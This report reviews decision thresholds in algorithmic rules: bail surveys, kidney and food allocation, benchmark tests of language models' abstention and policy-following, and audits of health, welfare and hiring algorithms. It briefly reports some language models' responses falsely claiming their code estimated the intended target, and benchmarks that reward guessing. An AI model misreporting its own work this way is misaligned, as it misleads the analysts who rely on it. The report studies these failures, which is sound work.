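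Another premise is that the harm falls only on the victim and the detainee. Crime and jail both frighten communities and cost money, but Stevenson and Mayson expect that including these effects wouldn't change the main result. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) lists harms from detention well beyond the loss of freedom, including wrongful convictions, lasting consequences for the detainee and harm to other members of society, as well as the expense of running jails. The benefit of detention may also be smaller than it looks. In *Research roundup*, a review for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) argues that even a day in jail makes people more likely to offend and to miss court. If so, detention would only postpone some of the five crimes counted as prevented.

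The count of five could also be too low, because it is based on arrests and police solve only about half of violent crimes. The true rate of offending might be nearer 5% a month, in which case the harm of detention would be about 20 times the benefit. Some violent crimes are far worse than the nonsexual assault in the survey, and others are less serious.

It is harder to tell whether people know how bad jail would be for them. People with experience of jail gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but that group includes people whose only experience was having a relative in jail. The results also vary between studies. Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed a similar survey to test whether prison sentences are proportionate to the harm of the crime. The two pairs compare their findings in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men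 to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference. All four accept that people may imagine or remember such experiences inaccurately.

Treating every day in jail as equally bad is also a simplification. If someone loses a job in the first week, two weeks in jail may be nearly as bad as a month, so the threshold for a two-week detention should be well above 50%.

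Finally, the calculation uses the median answer. Adding up everyone's harm would normally call for an average, but the average here depends on the unit. Suppose five people equate a serious assault with 5, 10, 30, 200 and 700 days in jail. The average is 189 days, which makes a month in jail about a sixth as bad as an assault. But if each person instead states how many assaults a month in jail is worth, the answers are 6, 3, 1, 0.15 and 0.04, and the average is about two. The median equates a month in jail with one assault either way, which is a good practical reason to use it. However, it does not reflect how strongly people on either side disagree, and a court would still have to decide whether a defendant who dreads jail more than most deserves a higher threshold.

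The 40-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error. Detention would still do 2.5 times as much harm as it prevents even if the true rate of violence is twice the arrest rate, jail is half as bad as respondents think, detainees count for half as much as victims, and each crime harms the community as much as its victim. Two more errors of that size would reverse the result. The survey therefore gives strong grounds for thinking that a high COMPAS score alone can't justify a month in jail, but weaker grounds for any exact threshold. It also doesn't rule out detaining someone when there is specific evidence of imminent violence, since that person's risk could be far above the group's 2.5%.

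### Public values in the allocation of kidneys and food

An agency that allocates a scarce good needs more than one exchange rate, because it has to rank people who differ in several ways. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used surveys to produce such a ranking. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. When several sets tie, the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

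Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online which characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys should and shouldn't consider. The most popular answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Age may have come first partly because the instructions used it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

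To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score so that

probability of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission got 0.24, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the healthy patient. The scores measure how consistently people choose one patient over another, not how strongly they prefer that patient. If everyone slightly preferred the healthy patient, the model would give that patient an enormously higher score. A score four times as high therefore doesn't mean that saving the patient is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues recognised this problem and replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. The algorithm then made almost the same matches, so in this use only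 the order mattered.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because they had not asked people whether they would rather save two patients of one kind or three of another. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the tie-breaking. But with it, patients with the highest-scoring profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Tie-breaking mostly affected patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match blood types, since most others found a match either way. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, which would need medical advice and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

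In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had a direct stake in the rule. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donations to organisations by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives for volunteers.

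The study began with 23 participants, including donors, volunteers, charity staff and people from the receiving organisations. Each trained a model of their own views by comparing pairs of possible recipients, and could also write explicit scoring rules. Those who built both kinds of model chose the one that represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a first place gets two points, a second place gets one and a third place gets none.

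Suppose one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. B wins with three points, A gets two and C gets one. If C closed, A and B would tie with one point each. So B's lead over A depends on a pantry that wasn't going to get the food, which is a well-known weakness of the Borda rule. Lee and colleagues chose the rule because it is simple and works well despite errors in the estimated preferences.

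When the researchers tested the resulting algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also saw it as fair. However, the researchers did not build models for the people who eat the food. They explained that these clients usually knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the receiving organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The algorithm therefore represents the views of the people who run the service much better than those of the people who receive the food.

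### People who change their answers

Building a rule from a survey means assuming people would give much the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people completed enough questions to be included.

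Participants' answers to easy cases hardly ever changed. In one hard case, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain 20 years but was obese. The group split 53% to 47%, and people departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 41% expected from tossing a coin at each of 20 repeats. Across both experiments, people changed their answers to the hard cases about 10% to 18% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six repeated comparisons.

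Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their minds most when a model of their other choices rated the two patients as nearly equal. These changes matter more when the developer wants a model of one person, such as a participant in the food project, than when a rule is based on the average view of many people, because random changes tend to cancel out in an average.

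Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the 38% of participants classed as least stable than for the 36% classed as most stable. For the least stable group, the error rate generally rose as the training data got older.

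Some participants relied more and more on the characteristic they thought most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case the later answers are better. A developer can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

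### Reasons that simple models miss

In a separate study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public to explain their choices between kidney patients. Half used cutoffs or other rules that don't fit a simple sum of points. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A model that gives one point for each year would treat the difference between one year and three the same as the difference between four and six, but for these people only the second matters, because it passes the five-year cutoff.

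Many also ignored small differences, even in characteristics they cared about. Others thought that a characteristic such as the number of dependents should only break ties, out of fairness to people without children. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

People can also make the same choice for different reasons. One person might rank a heavy drinker lower because drinking could damage the new kidney, and another because the patient is to blame for the illness. The two would agree about most drinkers but might disagree about one who had given up alcohol years ago. A model couldn't predict that disagreement if none of the choices it was trained on involved such a patient. This may be why most of the participants wanted people to supervise any AI used to allocate kidneys, though 13 of the 20 thought it could be useful.

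A better model still wouldn't show whether the preferences are just. Participants disagreed about whether to penalise obesity, for example, because it can result from poverty or genes. A larger survey could measure how many people hold each view, but it couldn't determine who is right. Stevenson and Mayson made a similar choice when they asked people about themselves instead of about George and Maria. If they are right that people would care less about George, the two versions would give courts different thresholds from the same public. They preferred the first-person version because of the presumption of innocence, not because of anything the respondents said.

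Surveys also can't show whether a rule would achieve what people want. A threshold based on the harm of an assault is useful only if detention prevents assaults, and respondents can't know whether it does. The food-donation algorithm did well on past donations, but the charity would have to use it to find out whether volunteers would make the trips it recommends.

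## Controlled tests of rules applied to and by language models

Developers can check some things about a rule before anyone uses it. In a controlled test, they choose the cases, work out the correct decisions in advance, and change one feature at a time to see its effect. These tests are especially important for language models, because a small change in wording can change what they do.

### When to answer and when to abstain

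The simplest rule for a language model's output is to answer or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring scheme that makes the threshold explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score from giving it is

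p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) This is the earlier threshold formula with B = 1 and C = t / (1 − t), and the average score per question is the net benefit of answering.

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers, which amounts to a threshold of zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for these tests teaches them to guess. They want evaluators to state the threshold in the prompt, because otherwise no single model can do best under every penalty, since heavier penalties favour more cautious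 models. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the use. Their scheme therefore tests whether a model can follow a threshold without checking that the threshold is right.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models give wrong answers when they should have abstained. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

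Leading models now know much more, but some still guess a lot. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct and a net score (correct minus wrong) of 67. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, or roughly 57% of those it didn't answer correctly. The lowest such rate on the page is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

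About 12 of every 91 answers Fable 5.2 gives are wrong. If its confidence were calibrated and it answered only when at least 90% sure, no more than a tenth should be wrong, so either its threshold is lower or it is overconfident. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would score 79 − 36 = 43 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 9, it would score −29, and a user who cared that much about errors would be better off with no answers. A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

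Researchers can estimate a model's threshold more directly by comparing its confidence with its choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in 1,000 trials with no stated threshold, Google's Gemma 27B was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer did only 0.63 times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

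### Models that ignore a stated threshold

Telling a model the threshold doesn't ensure that the model will apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule and its threshold. Others also told the model to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

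| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and reply format | 93% | 91% | 92% |

One line about the format raised abstention from 20% to 91%, while changing the threshold had little effect. An evaluator who saw only that increase might conclude that the models had become careful about the risk of error. With the scoring rule alone, all 12 models scored worse at the 75% threshold than they would have by never answering. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare the threshold with that probability, but their choices still barely changed with the threshold.

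Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Training might solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that earlier methods trained models with one fixed attitude to risk, and proposes training them to adapt to whatever target the prompt states. When Moon tried this with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. With training at four thresholds, the model answered more at 30% than at 50%. But in both cases, asking for a reply of a few words made the model answer over 90% of questions at the 75% threshold, where it had answered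 very few without that request.

### Tests with the wrong answers

Many organisations want language models to apply written rules, such as tax law or a refund policy, to individual cases. A benchmark for this skill needs correct reference answers, but *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) found that some reference answers contradict the policy they are supposed to apply. Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks by tracing answers to the source documents, running the programs that produced the answers and testing the scoring code.

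The tax form in the RuleArena Tax benchmark requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative, but the benchmark's program left out this instruction. In one case, the program therefore calculated a refund of $387 and marked a model wrong for correctly answering that the taxpayer owed $703. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers. When Xiao and Cai rescored the same responses from three models, the number accepted rose from 209 to 224, from 241 to 261, and from 195 to 220.

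A scoring error had a much larger effect on a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. The scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both faults raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 correct to between 87 and 91, and changed which model ranked first.

Other faults let bad decisions pass. One task in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, requires a model to tell managers what some equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. The scorer gave full marks to replies with the right total even if they were wrong about whether the budget covered it. In another benchmark, a reference program counted one dependent twice and omitted the taxpayer's own allowance. The two errors cancelled out, so the program still produced the right amount.

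Sometimes the policy and the facts don't support any single answer. Another LegalBench task involves a tax amount but omits the tax rates, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model misapplied the rule. PolicyGuardBench tests whether models can tell if a record of an agent's actions violates a policy, and it contains 279 groups of identical cases with conflicting labels. In one version of its test set, any model that gives identical cases the same answer must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels (about 0.5%), which is too few to affect most comparisons.

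Xiao and Cai's results show that a low score can come from errors in the test instead of the model. Training a model to match the faulty tax answers would teach it to break the rule. The results don't show how common such errors are, because Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks they could inspect and examined only selected cases in some of them.

### Names that override definitions

A model can get test cases right for reasons the test does not reveal. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studied models that choose between options without generating text. A developer gives each option a short name, such as "billing", and a definition that states the rule. The model returns a probability for each option. Jev, the first commercial product of this kind, appeared in September 2026. Azizi and colleagues tested open models with the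 same interface because they could inspect the code.

On ordinary classification tasks, one such model, LAYA-TD, was right 85% of the time with names and definitions, and 86% with the definitions deleted. Accuracy fell to 14% when a name contradicted its definition, because the model followed the name. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, since the name and definition normally point to the same answer.

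Azizi and colleagues therefore built PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets in which only the definition states the rule. One rule might be to escalate a ticket if a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund. They named the two options "escalate" and "hold", then A and B, and then swapped the meaningful names so that each had the other's definition. The table omits three systems that were too weak at the task for a clear comparison. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

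| System | Correct names | A and B | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 74% | 89% | 84% |
| LAYA-EN | 79% | 87% | 53% |
| VON | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B, a general language model | 72% | 88% | 87% |

For every system except VON, meaningful names made the decisions worse, even when the names were correct. The cause was one expression in the code. The LAYA models receive each option's name followed by its definition, while VON receives only the definition. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from LAYA's input, its accuracy stopped depending on what the options were called. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 86% with correct names and 23% with contradictory ones. Because they changed nothing else, this is much stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of two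 different systems.

Developers can run a similar check on a model they can't inspect by asking the same question twice with different option names. If the probabilities change, the names are affecting the decision. Naming the options A and B is the best fix when the definitions contain the whole rule. But it lowered LAYA-TD's accuracy on ordinary tasks by about 5 points, because the names carried useful information in those tasks. Telling the model to ignore the names helped by only about 1 point on PolicyBench.

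VON has a different fault that this check would miss. When the researchers put "Is it false that" before a yes-or-no question, all four specialised models gave nearly the same probability as before, so answers that had been right were now wrong. VON's accuracy fell from 74% to 26%.

### Keeping the threshold outside the model

A model may fail to apply a threshold stated in its prompt, so a developer can apply the threshold in separate code. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Palamadai Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that gives probabilities for YES, NO and TBD ("to be decided"). TBD, a category the model learns from examples, means that the evidence doesn't justify either action. A separate policy layer applies a threshold for each outcome and sends a case to TBD if no probability meets its threshold.

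Suppose the probabilities for a refund request are 72% for YES, 8% for NO and 20% for TBD. With a YES threshold of 70%, the system approves the refund. If the company raises the threshold to 80%, the same request goes to a person, and the model doesn't need retraining. For each case, the system records the model version, the policy version, the probabilities and the final decision. A reviewer can replay last month's cases under the new threshold to see which decisions would change. This separates the company's judgement about acceptable risk from the model's estimate, as Jeffrey wanted.

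A clear record doesn't make the decisions correct. On 44,597 test cases, the model chose the right category 83% of the time before the policy layer applied any thresholds, but it assigned 20% of the true TBD cases to YES or NO. It averaged 74% confidence when it mistook TBD cases for YES, so a 70% threshold would accept many of them as YES. The test cases also came mainly from datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, which are a poor substitute for actual refund requests. Palamadai Chandrasekaran says each new use needs its own calibration and validation.

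Moon asked the small open models how likely their answers were to be right, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold in separate code. The models answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as they should under a threshold rule. They answered 46% at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the system at the 75% threshold did worse than if it had abstained on every question. Elkan's hospital had the same problem when it used risk scores from a place with more disease.

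An external threshold also can't help if the model is more confident when it is wrong. This happened to LAYA-TD when the option names contradicted the definitions. It was normally more confident in a correct decision than in a wrong one 81% of the time, but this fell to 24% with the contradictory names. A system that acted on confident decisions and sent the rest to staff would tend to act on the mistakes. Azizi and colleagues suggest running each case with two sets of names and reviewing the cases where the decisions differ. On PolicyBench, this flagged 19% of cases and raised LAYA-TD's accuracy on the rest from 74% to 89%.

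### Models that choose what to predict

Analysts also use language models to build the risk scores that other rules depend on. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether the models choose the right outcome to predict. In one task, the model receives a description of a child-welfare hotline, a list of variables and ten example records, and writes code to predict whether someone will report a child again within six months. Hotline workers need to know the risk of another report if they don't investigate. The records don't show this for children they did investigate, because the services that followed may have prevented another report.

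Suppose 100 children have the same history. Workers investigated 80, and 8 of those were reported again. They did not investigate the other 20, and 10 of those were reported again. A model trained on all the records would put the risk at 18%, but the risk without an investigation may be 50%. The simplest solution is to train only on the children whom workers didn't investigate. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the later reports, and if workers sometimes left similar children uninvestigated.

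Zhang and Coston collected 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models on this task and two others, one about extra care for patients and one about job training. The table shows how often the code estimated the intended target.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
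| How decisions affect outcomes, in plain words | Six earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How decisions affect outcomes, in plain words | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Six earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could nearly always write suitable code once the prompt explained the problem, but they often failed to address it without that explanation. Their better results on job training may reflect familiarity, since the data came from a study that researchers who work on cause and effect have discussed for decades.

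Reading the explanation isn't enough to catch the error. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but included code that didn't account for this, though most of these responses warned that the code didn't predict what would happen without intervention. False assurances were rarer. When the prompt explained the setting in plain words, about 8% of the earlier models' responses claimed to estimate the intended target although the code or the description of it was wrong, compared with 2 of 1,350 responses from the newer models.

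Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts state the target in words and in mathematical notation, identify the past decision and the information available before it, and specify which records to use and what assumptions justify that choice. Analysts should then check the code, including which columns and records it uses, how it weights them and how it produces predictions. These checks are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they improve analysts' work. People may also be reluctant to overrule the model. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

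Code can also pass this test while predicting the wrong target for the decision. The healthcare task uses the cost of care as a proxy for illness, so even correct code would miss sick people who get little care.

### From test cases to real cases

Controlled tests are better at finding faults than at ruling out harm. If a model's decision changes when a developer renames an option, the developer can fix the problem before the model handles a real case. But a good score applies only to cases like those in the test. PolicyBench, for example, contains equal numbers of tickets that should and shouldn't be escalated. Suppose a model gets 95% of each kind right, and a company uses it where only 20 of every 1,000 tickets need escalation. It will escalate 19 of those 20, but also 49 that don't need it, so only 28% of the tickets it escalates will need escalation.

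What happens next depends on people who weren't part of the test. Staff might ignore escalated tickets, as hospital staff did with sepsis alerts, or they might check them carefully and catch most of the mistakes. Zhang and Coston likewise examined code without running it or observing anyone who used it. A child-welfare agency could build its risk score correctly and still not make children safer if its investigations don't help them or its workers ignore the score.

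## Audits of the decisions a rule has already made

An organisation that has used a rule for some time has records of the people scored, the decisions made, and often what happened next. Auditors can use those records to study real cases, including kinds that the developers never thought to test.

### Checking the proxy

Many large US health systems use commercial software to help choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the US each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which gives each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualify for enrolment automatically,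 while those from the 55th to the 96th may qualify, depending on what their doctor says.

The algorithm predicts the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. Sicker people usually cost more, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have less access to care.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $1,600 on each chronic illness of a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. If the programme's cutoff is $8,000, a white patient with four illnesses gets in and a Black patient with four does not. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no errors in either group, and would find the fault only by comparing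 the scores with a measure of health.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at a given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Eliminating this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers could find the cause because they had access to the training data and target, which companies usually keep private. Without that access, outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If the health system had lowered the cutoff for Black patients, it would have enrolled more of them, but it would still have picked the most expensive patients in each group over the sickest. Changing the target deals with both problems. When the researchers changed the model so that it also predicted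 how many chronic illnesses a patient would have in the next year, the bias fell by 84%, according to a summary by the health policy foundation NIHCM.

Omar reports in *Unaccountable AI* that the maker defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients got effective care. In the terms used earlier, the maker, as modeler, was handing responsibility for the choice of target to the hospitals, as decision-makers. A hospital can take this on only if it knows what the score predicts and where that differs from need, and Omar found it unclear whether the maker had told its customers about any risk of bias.

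*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. Doctors can record an illness only in patients they see, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the records may understate the gap. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones the programme would help most.

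Adding inputs to a model can make it worse when the outcome it predicts is a poor proxy for the one that matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there more often lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will therefore raise the score of the person who is less likely to commit a crime. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, leaving it out makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

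Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general condition. Developers should leave out a piece of information if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the information enters the model linearly. Applying the condition also requires knowing something about the true outcome. An auditor can check a health programme's proxy against medical records, which contain direct evidence of illness, but nobody has a full record of crimes. When the researchers studied 25,918 people arrested for felonies, they therefore had to simulate who would offend again.

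### Working out whose welfare a rule favours

Officials seldom say how much they value a benefit to one household relative to the same benefit to another. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, infer these relative values, called welfare weights, from a ranking of households. The earlier calculation for three bail rules inferred only a threshold from the officials' choice.

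Their example is PROGRESA, a programme that Mexico launched in 1997 to give cash to poor households. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about $20, on condition that families went for regular medical visits or sent their children to school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on income, housing materials, indigenous languages and other characteristics. The ranking gave an indigenous household about 1.8 times the priority of an otherwise similar non-indigenous household. Officials may have favoured indigenous households, or they may have valued everyone equally and put these households first because they gained more from the money.

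To separate the two explanations, Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much each household would gain. They could do this because the government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start the programme in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. On average, the transfers raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days among young children, but had little effect on missed school days. The researchers then let the effects vary with household characteristics to predict each household's gain. Consumption rose much more in Indigenous households than in others.

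The second step was to find the values that best explained the ranking. In the model, the value of giving the transfer to household i is

wᵢ × (1 + β₁gᵢ₁ + β₂gᵢ₂ + β₃gᵢ₃).

Here gᵢ₁, gᵢ₂ and gᵢ₃ are the household's predicted changes in consumption, sick days and missed school days, and each β is the value the rule places on that outcome. The 1 is the value of the transfer apart from those effects. The welfare weight wᵢ depends on the household's income and size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. Björkegren and colleagues searched for the weights and β values that made the actual ranking most probable, allowing for some random error in the ranking.

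As an example with one outcome and invented numbers, suppose household X would gain 2.2 times as much as household Y. If the rule gave equal weight to each household's gains, X would get 2.2 times the priority. If X gets only 1.8 times the priority, the rule gives each unit of X's gain 1.8 / 2.2, or about 82%, of the weight it gives a unit of Y's.

PROGRESA's ranking fits this pattern. The rule gave indigenous households an estimated weight about 16% lower than it gave otherwise similar households, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 20% lower. (The paper's figure of 17.4% comes from treating the logarithm, −0.174, as a percentage change.) A rule with equal weights would have given indigenous households even more priority than the actual rule did.

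In 2023, the researchers also asked 429 residents of Mexico which households should get priority for this kind of help. The table converts the paper's results into ratios. For example, a figure of 0.88 in the second row means the rule counts a benefit to a household as worth 88% of the same benefit to a household with half the income.

| Compared with an otherwise similar household | Priority in the original ranking | Weight implied by the original ranking | Weight implied by the 2003 revision | Weight residents chose |
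|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, concludes that residents' values were broadly similar to PROGRESA's, except that residents favoured indigenous households. This fairly describes which households get more weight, but the size of the weights differs greatly. The original rule valued a benefit to a household with an educated head at about half the usual amount, while residents would have reduced it by only 6%. The survey also can't rule out that residents were indifferent to income and household size. The government's 2003 revision of the score moved all four weights closer to the residents' answers.

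The β values imply that about 55% of the value that the rule placed on the programme came from the transfer itself, about 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling, although policy documents emphasised both. Officials may still have been sincere, since they may have relied on the conditions attached to the payments to improve health and schooling. But a ranking designed only to improve school attendance would have been very different, favouring smaller households with higher incomes.

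The weights describe the rule, and officials may not have intended them. If officials valued everyone equally but underestimated how much indigenous households would gain, their ranking could still imply a lower weight for those households. In that case the audit would have found a mistake that officials would want to correct.

Results also depend on what the analyst includes in the model. If officials favoured one ethnic group and the analyst left ethnicity out, the favouritism could show up as a preference for people with incomes typical of that group. For PROGRESA, some reasonable alternative models reverse the estimate for indigenous households. Their weight is higher than that of other households when the model measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or when it uses only eligibility instead of the full ranking. In both cases, their weight relative to other households is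 still smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. There is therefore good evidence that the ranking exaggerates how much the rule favoured indigenous households, but only weak evidence that the rule valued them less than other households.

Telling favouritism from larger gains also requires assuming that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much officials care about it. Björkegren and colleagues use the detailed mix of ages and sexes in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials wanted to favour households with young women, that preference could wrongly appear in the results as a concern with consumption.

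### Auditing hiring tools one job at a time

Hiring audits usually have a simpler aim, to check whether a tool selects people from different groups at similar rates. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show that the result can depend on how the auditor groups the data. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, had screened all the applicants.

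Applicants to these positions play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 on how closely they play like current staff, which is a proxy for being good at the job. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Positions attract an average of 2,404 applications, so a manager is unlikely to look at anyone the model doesn't recommend.

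Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule, described earlier, to each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group failed this test and the gap in selection rates was too large to attribute to chance. They also corrected for the number of positions tested, because with several hundred positions, some would fail by chance.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
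|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled rate as a share of the white rate | 91% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

When the data are pooled, every group passes easily, as researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported. But about 26% of applications from Black applicants and about 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on the applicant's own group. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

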